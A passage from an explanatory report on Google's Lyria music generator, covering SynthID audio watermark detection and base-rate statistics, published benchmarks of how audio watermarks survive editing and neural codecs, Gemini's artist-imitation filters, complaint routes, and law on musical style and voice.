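The list of partners is less useful for music than it looks, because OpenAI is the only one of the four outside companies that clearly marks audio. It began on 31 July 2026 with "supported audio" from ChatGPT and the API, according to an update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), which does not mention music. Nvidia uses SynthID on videos from its Cosmos models, ITdaily reports. Neither Nvidia nor Kakao appears to have announced that it marks audio, and Apple's plans for sound are unknown.

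The Detector can also miss audio that carries a SynthID watermark. ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices, uses SynthID and has its own detector, but it was not on Google's October list. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* warns that Google's checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome cannot yet find the company's watermarks. If Gemini finds no SynthID watermark in a song, the song may still have one.

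The companies' marks must differ in some way that software can read, perhaps through a payload or a separate secret pattern for each company, because Gemini would recognise them all if they were identical.

OpenAI publishes more about how outsiders can use its checker than Google does. Its developer guide, *Content provenance*, explains how to check files automatically through an API. The API has strict limits, but organisations can apply to raise them. It can return the model's name and the time the file was generated, although either may be missing. Audio is limited to 60 seconds, so most songs would need cutting. OpenAI tells developers to treat a negative result as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the file or that OpenAI's tools did not. It also forbids repeated queries aimed at removing a watermark.

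### What a result proves

Google has published no error rates for songs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people upload 1,000 songs to a website, and 400 of them are AI-made. Lyria made 20 of the 400, and generators that don't use SynthID made the other 380. A checker finds the watermark in 19 of the 20 Lyria songs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 980 songs that Lyria didn't make.

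| Origin of the song | Flagged | Clean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyria | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other AI generators | 0.4 | 379.6 | 380 |
| People | 0.6 | 599.4 | 600 |
| All songs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. In a typical batch, the checker flags about 20 songs, of which 19 come from Lyria, so a flag is right about 95% of the time. Some of the false flags fall on songs from other AI generators, so about 97% of flagged songs are AI-made.

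Of the 980 songs that come back clean, 380 are AI-made, or about 39%. A song picked at random had a 40% chance of being AI-made before the check, so a clean result barely changes that chance.

The same clean result is strong evidence that Lyria did not make the song, but hardly any evidence that the song was made without AI. Lyria made 20 of every 1,000 songs checked, but only about one of every 1,000 that came back clean.

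A more accurate checker would not help with the general question of whether a song is AI-made. If it caught all 20 Lyria songs, about 39% of the clean songs would still be AI-made, because the other 380 AI-made songs have no watermark to find. It would help if more companies added a mark that the checker can read. If all the other generators did so and the checker caught 95% of their songs too, about 3% of the clean songs would be AI-made.

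A flag's reliability depends on how common Lyria songs are. If *s* is the share of songs that come from Lyria, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

chance that a flag is right = *ts* / (*ts* + *f*(1 − *s*))

In the example, *s* is 0.02, *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 95%. In the next table, *t* stays at 0.95 while *s* and *f* change.

| Lyria songs per 1,000 | False positive rate | Chance that a flag is right |
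| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 20 | 1% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 95% |

If only two songs in 1,000 come from Lyria, about a third of the same checker's flags are wrong. The checker is as accurate as before, but there are fewer Lyria songs to find and almost as many other songs it could flag by mistake. A website that checked every upload would therefore need a very low false positive rate. If someone already has reason to suspect a particular song, perhaps because its uploader has praised Lyria elsewhere, the song is more likely to come from Lyria to begin with. They can then put more trust in a flag.

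Missed watermarks reduce a flag's reliability much less. Suppose editing has destroyed half of the marks, so the checker finds only 10 of the 20 Lyria songs. It still raises only about one false alarm, so a flag is right about 91% of the time. But half of the Lyria songs now go undetected, which is a problem for anyone trying to find them all.

A clean result is weak evidence for a musician accused of using AI. It would help if the accusation was specifically about Lyria and the musician submitted the original file, but it is almost useless against a general accusation. Dated demos or separate recordings of each instrument would be a better defence there.

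## How well audio watermarks survive editing and compression

Someone may have converted a Lyria 3 song, sped it up and added it to a video before anyone checks it for a watermark. If those steps can destroy the watermark, failing to find one is weak evidence about where the song came from.

In 2023 Google DeepMind wrote that it had designed SynthID's audio watermark to stay detectable after many common changes, such as added noise, MP3 compression, and speeding the track up or slowing it down. In a 2024 version of its SynthID page, it made the firmer claim that the mark is "robust to many common modifications". Google's *SynthID Detector*, the 2025 announcement of the early checking website, mentions only "a range of transformations".

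Google has published no figures to support these statements, and it has not said how much noise or how large a speed change the mark can survive. Nobody outside Google seems to have published a test of SynthID on Lyria songs either. AI Magazine (2026) says the mark also survives re-recording, a claim Google does not make in those three places, but gives no test result.

Researchers have tested other audio watermarks in detail, including some that work much like SynthID. Their results are the best available guide, though an indirect one, to how well SynthID survives editing and compression.

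### What ordinary handling does to a mark

**Lossy compression** is the first change to a song, often made before the user has heard it. Google's sample code for developers saves a new Lyria clip as an MP3, and a website may compress the file again when somebody posts it. Each round removes detail that listeners can't hear, along with any part of the watermark hidden in that detail.

**Changes of speed and pitch** move the mark away from where the detector checks for it. Playing a song 5% faster turns a 1,000-hertz tone into a 1,050-hertz one, and a note one minute in comes about three seconds early. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that in tests on generated speech, speed changes of 2% or more removed most of nearly every watermark. A 2% change shifts the pitch by about a third of a semitone, which many listeners wouldn't notice. Pitch shifts removed every watermark added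 after the speech was generated.

**Trimming** leaves the detector less audio to analyze and removes its starting point. A detector designed to read the pattern from the first second then has to locate the pattern again.

**Mixing** adds sound that has nothing to do with the mark. In the textbook example of a simple watermark, a marked song with 10,000 values scored 5 on average, and the detector caught 97% of such songs. If somebody talks over the music at about the same strength, the random part of the score grows by a factor of √2 and the average falls to 3.5. That is as bad as losing half the song, and the detector catches 67%. If the speech is twice as strong as the music, it catches about 20%. (This treats the two sounds as simply adding up in the spectrogram, which is only roughly true.)

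**Re-recording** a song with a phone damages the audio in several ways at once. A small loudspeaker loses the bass, echoes in the room blur each sound into the next, the microphone adds noise, and the phone compresses the result.

**A neural codec** uses one network to turn the audio into a short code and another to build new audio from that code. The new version can sound almost the same, but the codec copies none of the original waveform, so a mark survives only if the code happens to capture it. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that this makes most existing marks vulnerable, including those placed in a spectrogram, like SynthID's. Streaming services generally use older formats, so a song is probably more likely to go through a neural codec in an AI editing tool.

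### The 2025 benchmark

In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues at Sony (2025) tested four published watermarks against 20 kinds of processing. They used uncompressed recordings of speech, environmental sounds and music. The music included solo guitar, opera and 240 tracks in twelve genres. Of the four, AudioSeal writes its mark into the waveform, while SilentCipher, Timbre and WavMark work on a spectrogram. Each mark carried about five bits per second.

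Five expert listeners helped set two levels of processing, a mild one that was nearly inaudible and a harsh one that was audible but still acceptable. The researchers then measured how often the software recovered the whole hidden message. The table gives their results for some of the harsh settings, averaged over all types of sound.

| Processing | AudioSeal | SilentCipher | Timbre | WavMark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
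| Background noise | 95% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| MP3 | 92% | 14% | 92% | 29% |
| Tempo change | 72% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Reverberation | 22% | 45% | 57% | 73% |
| EnCodec (neural codec) | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Descript Audio Codec (neural codec) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the four watermarks survived MP3 compression well. SilentCipher didn't, and milder compression only raised its figure to 17%. Turning the waveform upside down makes no audible difference, but it destroyed every AudioSeal message and hardly affected the other three watermarks.

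These percentages are not detection rates. A mark can still be detected when its message is damaged, as Google found with its image watermark. Özer and colleagues give detection rates only for untouched files, where all four systems detected 97% to 100% of the marks.

Three of the four systems recovered fewer messages from music than from speech. Averaged over all the harsh processing, SilentCipher recovered 62% of messages from speech but 49% from music, while AudioSeal and WavMark did four or five percentage points worse on music. Timbre recovered 78% from both, although its developers had trained it only on speech. Most of the newer research uses speech, so its results may somewhat overstate how well watermarks survive in songs.

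The researchers also retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher on the same kinds of processing. On music, AudioSeal's average rose from 68% to 81% and SilentCipher's from 49% to 79%. Neither recovered any messages from audio compressed with the Descript codec, even though the training had included it.

Özer and colleagues think the problem is fundamental. A watermark has to be inaudible, and a codec saves space by discarding what listeners can't hear, so a perfect codec would always remove a perfectly inaudible watermark. AudioSeal partly survived EnCodec because its network is based on EnCodec's, but this didn't help against a different codec.

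The argument is strong for a mark that software adds to a finished recording, but weaker for one that a generator adds as it makes the song, because the generator can make a slightly different song that is just as good. The difference may be audible, but listeners have no unmarked original to compare the song with.

### Marking a song while the model makes it

*MusicMark* (Yun, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a watermarking module to ACE-Step, an open music generator that, like Lyria 3, removes noise from a numerical code step by step. At each step, the module feeds in a 16-bit message alongside the lyrics and style description, so the message helps to shape the song. Training adjusts only the module and a detector, leaving the generator unchanged, and penalizes drifting too far from the song that the same prompt and starting noise would otherwise have produced.

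The researchers ran the tests on music, using 2,000 sets of lyrics and style descriptions. For comparison, they adapted AudioSeal to stereo music and trained it on the same songs with the same distortions. This version, AudioSeal-M, marks the song after generation.

In the table, "detected" is the share of correct verdicts on an equal mix of marked and unmarked songs, so guessing would score 50%. "Message" is the share of marked songs whose 16 bits were all decoded correctly.

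| Processing | AudioSeal-M detected | AudioSeal-M message | MusicMark detected | MusicMark message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MP3 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Half the song cut away | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed change | 100% | 0% | 100% | 68.5% |
| EnCodec | 98.2% | 0% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Descript Audio Codec | 57.2% | 0% | 100% | 34.2% |
| SNAC (another neural codec) | 50.5% | 0% | 100% | 26.1% |
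| New singing voice, then a cut | 99.9% | 0.5% | 99.3% | 81.3% |

The training of MusicMark's detector included EnCodec but not the other two codecs, which makes its results on those two more impressive. The last row simulates an edit that happens to songs online, in which software replaces the singer's voice, keeps the accompaniment, and cuts out a clip.

After a cut or a speed change, AudioSeal-M's message was lost, but its detector was still right every time about whether a watermark was present. After compression with the Descript codec or SNAC, the detector's accuracy was close to chance.

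The perfect scores need some caution. Apart from the changes of singer, each row is based on about 111 songs, so a detector with a true error rate of 2% or 3% could still have made no errors. That sample is also too small to show whether the detector would wrongly flag one human song in a thousand, which matters a lot for a public checker.

Much of MusicMark's advantage seems to come from when it inserts the mark. When Yun and colleagues inserted the message at the last stage instead, where the generator turns its code into sound, the share of messages that survived neural codecs fell from 48.6% to 10.2%. Listeners rated the overall quality of MusicMark's songs at 3.62 on average, against 3.64 for ACE-Step's unmarked ones. But the method needs a new module for every generator. Google avoided this with images by marking them after they were generated.

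Models that don't use diffusion can be watermarked in another way. MusicGen, for example, generates music as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of sound from a neural codec's fixed vocabulary. A secret key can divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model picks green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. To check a file, the detector turns the sound back into tokens and counts the green ones.

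The weak point is turning the sound back into tokens, because the codec often returns a different token from the one the model chose. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, noticed that the codec tends to swap the same tokens for each other. They grouped those tokens into clusters and coloured whole clusters green or red, so most swaps no longer change the colour.

In the simplest version of the scheme, the detector's average score is:

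score = √N × (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)) × r

Here N is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, g is the share of the model's output tokens that are green, and r is the chance that a token is recovered correctly. With N = 800, γ = 0.25 and g = 0.40, the average score is 3.9 if 40% of tokens are recovered correctly. It is 7.8 if 80% are recovered in the right cluster and g stays the same.

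Milis and colleagues worked mainly on speech, but they also tested 500 MusicGen clips of about four seconds each. They report the strength of the evidence for a watermark as an exponent, where 2 means a 1-in-100 chance that an unmarked clip would contain so many green tokens, and 9 means one in a billion. The plain token scheme averaged 9 and the clustered one averaged 28.

| Processing of the music clips | Plain tokens | Clusters |
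| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.1 | 28.5 |
| MP3 | 9.0 | 27.9 |
| Descript Audio Codec | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| Half the clip cut away | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| 10% faster | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Everything below 1,000 hertz removed | 1.3 | 0.7 |

These are averages, so some clips will have done much worse. The clustered scheme probably lost most of its strength after cutting because the clips were shorter, since halving the number of tokens would alone bring 28.5 down to about 15. Removing the low frequencies defeated both schemes. The clusters also changed the music more, raising a standard automatic measure of the distance between marked and unmarked music from 0.33 to 1.26. There was no listening test for the music.

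Milis and colleagues acknowledge that changes in timing remain the main weakness of token schemes. Trimming a fraction of a token from the start puts every later token boundary in the wrong place. A detector can try many starting points, but this takes more computing and raises the chance of a false alarm. Marking during generation therefore doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive ordinary editing. In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, cropping removed almost all of the paper's own generation-time mark for speech but did not affect marks added after generation.

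### The price of robustness

A mark added to finished audio can also survive neural codecs if its developers train it to, at least in speech. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) started from Timbre, a watermarking method that changes the strength of frequencies in a spectrogram and reuses the original phase. They trained it on audio passed through the neural codec FACodec, then tested it on 2,620 clips of people reading aloud.

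Each detector was set to flag 1% of unmarked clips, and results were reported as F1 scores, which combine missed marks and false alarms. If the test had equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips, as the scores suggest, CRAW's detector caught about 96% of marked clips after FACodec, 98% after EnCodec and 71% after TiCodec. CRAW had not been trained on EnCodec or TiCodec. On the same assumption, none of the detectors for five rival watermarks caught more than about 15% after any of the three codecs.

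Chernin and Fetaya tested each addition to Timbre on 200 clips, and the results show how much audio quality was lost in exchange for robustness. PESQ is an automatic score for speech quality, and they treat anything above 4 as close to transparent. The detection rates are again calculated from F1 scores.

| Version | PESQ | Caught after EnCodec | Caught after TiCodec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timbre's design | 4.02 | 4% | 1% |
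| With codec training | 3.06 | 100% | 82% |
| With a detector that picks the most useful moments | 3.58 | 100% | 91% |
| With the mark removed where it hurts quality most | 4.09 | 87% | 52% |
| With each message bit sent three times | 4.01 | 98% | 73% |

Codec training immediately solved most of the robustness problem but made the speech sound clearly worse. The later steps restored the quality but lost some of the robustness. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for a speech watermark placed in a codec's own tokens.

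SilentCipher has the same trade-off on music. When Özer and colleagues retrained it to withstand more processing, they deliberately allowed a stronger watermark, which ended up about 17 decibels louder relative to the music.

It is also hard to establish that a watermark is inaudible. SilentCipher had the best automatic quality scores of the four original systems in the Sony benchmark, and it did well with listeners in *Multi-bit Audio Watermarking* (2025). But listeners in Yun and colleagues' test rated songs it had marked only 2.74 overall, well below the 3.64 for unmarked ones. In that test, SilentCipher had made the music noticeably quieter. How audible a watermark is may depend on the kind of recording.

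A longer message is also harder to read correctly, because each bit gets fewer values. In the textbook example, if the program divides its 10,000 values among the bits of a 4-bit message, each bit gets 2,500 values and an average score of 2.5. The detector then reads the whole message correctly in about 98% of songs. With 16 bits, each gets only 625 values and an average score of 1.25. About 11% of the bits are then wrong, and the detector reads the whole message correctly in only one song in six. To bring each bit's score back to 2.5, the program would need a song four times as long or a mark twice as strong.

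*Multi-bit Audio Watermarking* also reports that, in practice, watermarks with more bits were generally less resistant to processing. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that a system needs no message if it only has to detect whether a watermark is present. Such a system can avoid this tradeoff.

### What this suggests about SynthID

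Google's claims that its watermark survives noise and MP3 compression are plausible, because several published systems survive both and Google can train its detector on as much processed Lyria music as it likes. Its claim about speed is plausible for small changes, since AudioSeal-M and MusicMark both stayed detectable on music. It's impossible to say how large a change the watermark survives, because other watermarks failed at a 2% change and Google gives no range.

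Neural codecs are the biggest unknown, and Google doesn't mention them among its three examples. SynthID seems to mark finished audio through a spectrogram, as Timbre does, and both neural codecs in the Sony benchmark erased every Timbre message. But CRAW uses the same basic method and survived codecs well, so SynthID's design alone doesn't show whether its watermark would survive. That depends largely on whether Google trained the watermark on neural codecs, which it hasn't disclosed.

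Percentages from other systems can't be applied to SynthID, because results vary widely even for the same watermark. After compression with EnCodec, AudioSeal's message survived in 65% of files in the Sony benchmark but in only 18% of songs in the MusicMark tests. AudioSeal's detector still correctly judged whether a watermark was present every time in the MusicMark tests, while Chernin and Fetaya's figures imply that it detected the watermark in only about 8% of speech clips. They compressed the audio to 6 kilobits per second and judged presence by counting correct message bits, although AudioSeal has a separate score for presence. SynthID's public checkers give a yes-or-no answer, so the relevant test would measure its presence score.

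Testing how well SynthID survives editing and compression would be slow for an outsider. The Gemini app allows about ten audio checks a day, so one person would need 100 days to check 1,000 files, and Google bans bulk checking in SynthID Detector. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) tested six watermarks, of which the closed commercial one was Perth, from the speech company Resemble AI. Some people will also try to remove or forge marks on purpose, and Google aims to make this too expensive to do at scale.

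*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) says that a watermark can support a claim about origin under the conditions in which it was tested. Google has not published those conditions for SynthID's audio mark. A detected mark is still good evidence, since ordinary editing is far more likely to erase a mark than to create one. If a checker finds no mark in a sped-up clip with someone talking over it, an AI-music classifier may not help, because some classifiers also fail when the speed or pitch changes.

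## What the Gemini app refuses, alters or filters

Google's limits on imitation have to keep the Gemini app from making certain songs at all, whereas a watermark helps only once a song exists. If a user asks for a song about a lost umbrella in the style of Taylor Swift, for example, Google can act through the way it trained the model, when it reads the prompt, when it checks the finished track, and after someone complains.

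### What a singer's name does to the prompt

Under the February rule, the app uses a named artist only as "broad creative inspiration", in the words of Yawili and Hamed Torres. So it should accept the umbrella request and produce a song, though Swift's name changes the result. Google stated the rule more bluntly in March, saying that Lyria 3 and Gemini "do not mimic artists".

Google says in its guide to Lyria 3.5 that, for outside developers, the filters block "prompts that request specific artist voices or the generation of copyrighted lyrics".

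Read literally, this rule blocks "sung by Taylor Swift" but does not mention "in the style of Taylor Swift". The February rule covers any prompt that names an artist, so in the app even "sung by Taylor Swift" should produce a song, but in someone else's voice.

The block predates the September release of Lyria 3.5 to every Gemini user. *Google Lyria Explained* (2026), an August guide from the video-software company invideo, already lists it among the limits of the Lyria 3 models for developers. Constantin described the block in an article about the September release and noted that it closely matches what the Munich court had just found Suno liable for, though Google has not connected the two.

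Google does not seem to have announced any change for the app, so the rule from February and March is the latest one it has published there. On the app's music page, Google advises users to describe a voice by gender, texture and range, as in "airy female soprano", and does not mention named artists. The app may now also block requests for a particular voice, but Google hasn't documented this.

Google has not explained how a name becomes "inspiration" either. One way is to replace the name with a description before the music model receives the prompt, as the rival generator Udio does. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports that Udio turned Taylor Swift's name into tags such as "alt-pop", "synthpop" and "romantic". Google may do something similar, since PPC Land reports that Lyria 3.5 uses an internal prompt rewriter that users can't see.

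The musicians suing over Lyria's training allege that, in the first step of training, Google removed information identifying the artists. Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* reports that Google quotes this allegation in its own defence. If the allegation is true, Lyria may never have learned which recordings were Swift's. The model could then make little use of her name until other software translated it into musical terms.

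Replacing a singer's name doesn't prevent imitation, because a detailed description can still produce a similar voice. *The Artist is Present* (2025) reports that descriptive prompts alone got Udio to produce vocals remarkably similar to a known singer's. Someone who hears such a resemblance in a Lyria song can't see the rewritten prompt to check whether the description caused it.

Google's service for businesses may catch prompts that describe an artist, such as Taylor Swift, without naming them. Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* mentions "recitation checking and artist intent checks" without explaining either. An artist intent check could be software that judges whether a user wants music like a particular artist's, which might catch such prompts, or it could be a simple search for names.

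### What Google did to the model

The prompt then reaches a model that Google trained with safety in mind. Google DeepMind lists the precautions in the model card but doesn't link any of them specifically to imitation.

Before training, Google removed duplicates from the audio data and filtered it for safety and quality. Removing duplicates probably makes the model less likely to copy existing songs, because models tend to memorise data that is repeated many times in training, and a hit song can appear online in hundreds of copies. The card also lists "conditional pre-training" but doesn't specify the condition.

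Google then fine-tuned the model on further examples and trained it on feedback from people and from "critics", presumably other AI models that score its output. Such training could steer Lyria away from famous voices if the people and critics gave low scores to songs that imitated those voices, but nothing on the card shows that they did. Finally, specialists from outside the development team red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to get it to break the rules.

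Google gives no results for these measures, so the card doesn't show how often the red team got a recognisable voice or melody out of Lyria, or whether it tried. Google reports results only for quality, saying without figures that Lyria 3 has better audio fidelity than Lyria 2 and follows prompts more accurately. The second improvement could make imitation easier, since the model should also follow a detailed description of somebody's sound more accurately.

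### Three ways to check a finished track

Google's filters next compare the finished umbrella song with "existing content". Google has not specified what that content is, which features the filters compare, or what happens after a match. The app might withhold the track, or make another one without telling the user. The "recitation checking" in the business version is probably a similar step, if recitation means reproducing existing material.

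*On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) distinguishes exact reproductions of training material from approximate ones, which may share only a melody, a rhythm or a timbre. No single method finds every kind. Google could use audio fingerprints to find copied recordings, melody and lyric matching to find copied compositions, and voice matching to find imitated singers. Google has not disclosed which of these methods it uses.

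A common kind of audio fingerprint uses the strongest points in a song's spectrogram. Software stores pairs of these points as short codes, each made up of two frequencies and the time between them. To check a new track, it looks up the track's codes in an index of known recordings. A few codes will match by accident. But if dozens match the same recording, and each occurs 41 seconds later in that recording than in the track, the track almost certainly contains a piece of it.

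Google's Content ID system, which finds copyrighted music in videos uploaded to YouTube, holds over 50 million reference files, according to the complaint quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*. Content ID would be an obvious choice for Lyria's filter, but Google hasn't said that the Gemini app uses it.

Fingerprints would rarely catch a Lyria song, because a new recording matches nothing in the catalogue. That would be true even if the umbrella song's chorus copied a Swift hit's tune note for note. A fingerprint would help only if Lyria had memorised a passage well enough to reproduce its sound almost exactly.

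To find a copied composition, software has to recognise the same words or tune in a new performance. Words are easier to recognise than tunes. Lyria returns each song's lyrics to developers as text, so a filter can compare them with a lyrics database without transcribing the singing. It can easily find long runs of identical words, but it may miss a translation or a close paraphrase. It also can't distinguish, from the words alone, a songwriter who pastes in her own published lyrics from somebody who has stolen them.

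Tunes are harder because the software has to pick them out from everything else playing. *ARIA* (2026), a framework for tracing which training songs influenced a generated one, compares rhythm, harmony and timbre but leaves out melody because no one can yet extract it reliably from a full mix. *MelodySim* (2025) describes a way around this problem, which is to train a neural network on several versions of each song. The versions differ slightly in melody and greatly in the other parts and instruments, so the network learns to treat versions of the same tune as similar.

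*Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well software recognises songs that an AI has re-created. The researchers took 1,219 twenty-second excerpts from around the disputed passages in 70 real plagiarism allegations. Three AI models then made new versions of the excerpts. The researchers also changed the pitch by up to four semitones and the tempo by up to 10%.

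Two tests used CLEWS, a system that recognises cover versions. It turns each excerpt into a list of 1,024 numbers. The simple test adds up the differences between two lists and reports a match if the total is no more than about 986. The second test gives the individual differences to a classifier so that it can learn which combinations are typical of a copy. In the table, "found" is the share of true matches that a test reported, and "correct" is the share of its reported matches that were true.

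| Relation to the original | Simple test: found | Simple test: correct | Classifier: found | Classifier: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same recording, new pitch or tempo | 95.2% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 87.2% |
| Human song in a plagiarism dispute | 30.6% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| AI re-creation | 15.0% | 84.3% | 56.5% | 75.1% |
| AI re-creation, new pitch or tempo | 10.3% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% |

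The simple test easily recognises sped-up or transposed recordings but misses 85% of the AI re-creations. With two of the three AI models, re-creating a song raises the total difference nearly to its maximum, so the total no longer separates copies from unrelated songs. The classifier does better because the pattern of the differences still contains some evidence, but it still misses over 40% of the re-creations, and about a quarter of the matches it reports among the re-creations are wrong.

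The researchers also tested a lyrics-matching system called WEALY. It found 51.5% of the AI re-creations, but fewer than half of the matches it reported in that test were correct. The excerpts used the original human vocals, which the researchers had put back over the AI-made music, so the result doesn't show how well WEALY would recognize copied lyrics in AI-generated singing.

An early version of Koutsikos and colleagues' classifier did well because five of its inputs happened to reveal how the researchers had made each excerpt. These inputs were markers showing whether the excerpts contained usable singing. A classifier trained on the markers alone, with no information about the music, scored 0.836 on a scale that runs to 1 and gives extra weight to avoiding false matches. The researchers removed the markers, and their final system scored 0.803.

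These percentages don't apply directly to Lyria, because the AI models in the experiment worked from the original recording, while Lyria works from words and pictures. But the false matches would be a serious problem for any filter. The overall results imply that the simple test wrongly matched about 1% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, a new track compared with 50 million recordings would wrongly match about 500,000 of them.

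The real figure would be much lower, because the researchers chose two-thirds of the unrelated pairs for being hard to tell apart. But even an error rate a thousand times smaller would leave about 500 false matches for every new song. Google would need a far stricter threshold, which would let more copies through. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend using their system to pick out cases for experts to review. The Gemini app delivers a song within seconds, which leaves no time for that review.

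Fingerprints and melody matching would both miss a song that imitates a singer's voice but has a new tune. Voice matching software can separate the singing from the instruments, then use a neural network to turn the singing into a list of numbers that describes the voice rather than the words or notes. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists. The comparison can fail if the recording has heavy vocal effects or the singer changes her voice from song to song. It can also confuse people who sound alike.

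Voice matching needs a stored sample of every singer it protects, so famous singers are more likely to benefit than unknown ones. If a prompt names Taylor Swift, a filter could compare the song only with her voice, which would avoid most accidental matches. But storing singers' voices would be legally awkward for Google, because the musicians suing it already accuse it of extracting "voiceprints" without permission.

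YouTube's head of music, Lyor Cohen, told industry partners in March that YouTube would use systems like Content ID to "build new guardrails for likeness detection", as Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* reports. Google hasn't said whether these guardrails apply to songs made in the Gemini app.

### How closely Lyria imitates real artists

Nobody seems to have published a measured comparison of Lyria's songs with those of the artists they resemble. The most useful evidence is an experiment by a reporter for the Korean news site Digital Today who had studied at a music college and wanted a track in the style of Kendrick Lamar's "HUMBLE."

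The reporter first asked for a breakdown of the song to use as a prompt. The answer described hardcore hip-hop and trap at 150 beats per minute, with deep electronic bass and a distorted piano. The reporter changed only the key, from E-flat minor to A minor, to avoid copying. Lyria's track had a repeated low piano note, which made the reporter think anyone would hear the resemblance to "HUMBLE." But the voice was unlike Lamar's and closer to Eminem's.

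This fits Google's promise to borrow a style without mimicking the artist, but the evidence is one track, judged by one listener who knew which song to listen for. The prompt also seems to have described the music without naming Lamar, so it may not have tested the rule about names. In a second attempt, the reporter asked for backing vocals in the style of the R&B singer H.E.R., and the app made the track. That suggests the app accepts prompts that name artists, although the reporter didn't compare the vocals with hers.

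The output filter evidently let the first track through. It may not check arrangements, or the resemblance may have been too weak to trigger it. The comparison with Eminem also suggests that a filter that checks only for the artist a user asked for would miss a song that avoids that singer's voice but ends up close to another's.

Google argued in court in June that the musicians suing it "identify no infringing output", according to Music Business Worldwide. That is a reasonable objection to their complaint, but it doesn't show how often Lyria copies, because to identify an infringing song the musicians would have had to find one among everything users have made or produce one themselves.

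### Where a singer can complain

If the umbrella song gets past the filters and sounds like Swift, Google relies on people to report it. Users must follow Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which bans violating other people's intellectual property and privacy rights and, according to Google DeepMind's summary, also covers misrepresentation. Playing the song to friends as a joke about Swift probably breaks no rule, but uploading it as a leaked Swift single would be misleading even if it copied none of her music.

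For songs made through Google's business service, the *Lyria music generation prompt guide* directs people to a form for reporting suspected abuse on Google Cloud.

Google has a form for people whose likeness somebody has imitated with its AI, but it covers only pictures and videos created in the Gemini app. As of June 2026, Google stated that people could not upload an audio file as part of a complaint, so a singer could not submit a recording that imitated their voice. The form also requires a personal Google account and a selfie check, which can confirm whose face appears in a video but not whose voice is on a recording.

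The form automatically checks whether Google's AI made an uploaded image or video. If the system decides it didn't, the person can't submit the complaint. This saves Google from investigating other companies' output, but it might turn away a victim whose copy has lost its watermark. A similar check could work for songs. If Google upholds a complaint, it may block or restrict the account of the user who made the file. It doesn't update the person who complained on the investigation.

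Google directs requests to remove illegal content to its general reporting site, which seems to be the main route for a singer with a complaint about a song. Google can take down only what is on its own services, so if the user has put the umbrella song on another company's streaming service, the singer has to contact that company.

### Who owns a style or a voice

All these rules distinguish style, which Google lets users borrow, from the things it tries to stop them from copying. Copyright law similarly protects the particular way a songwriter expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. To apply this to a disputed song, courts and musicologists usually examine melody, harmony and rhythm separately, according to *ARIA*. A general style, such as confessional lyrics over soft synthesisers, is normally unprotected.

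Many musicians object that this rule suits human imitators better than machines. A band imitating another has to learn the songs, write its own and find an audience, and it can release only so many. A generator can supply thousands of imitations a day to people who might otherwise have played the original artist. The musicians suing Google also argue that it used their recordings to build the product that now competes with them. Their lawyers, Loevy + Loevy, accuse it in *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music* of copying the work of millions of musicians and launching "a competing product to 750 million people".

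A right to a style would be very hard to limit. If Lamar owned the combination of trap drums and a distorted low piano note, he could stop human rappers from using it too, and earlier musicians could make the same claim against him. Nearly every genre began with people imitating someone. Musicians can object to training on recordings without permission even if courts never recognize a right to a style.

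Voices are different because other laws can protect them. In 1988 a US appeals court sided with the singer Bette Midler against Ford. Ford's advertising agency had licensed a song she had recorded, then hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. The court agreed that copyright doesn't cover a voice, but held that advertisers can't deliberately imitate a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. By that reasoning, an umbrella song in Swift's recognisable voice could be unlawful in an advertisement even if its words and tune were new.

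The musicians suing Google make a related claim, false endorsement, under US trademark law. Google replied that the musicians can't plausibly claim that their voices are "sufficiently distinctive or well-known to function as trademarks", or that any listener has mistaken a Lyria song for one of theirs. If the court accepts this, Swift will have a much better claim than a Chicago band with a few thousand listeners. A voice filter is also less likely to have the band in its catalogue.

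The musicians' voiceprint claim relies on an Illinois law that bans companies from capturing and storing biometric information without permission, so they needn't be famous or show that any song sounds like them. In ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, said such claims could let musicians avoid the fair use defence, which allows some copying without permission under US copyright law.

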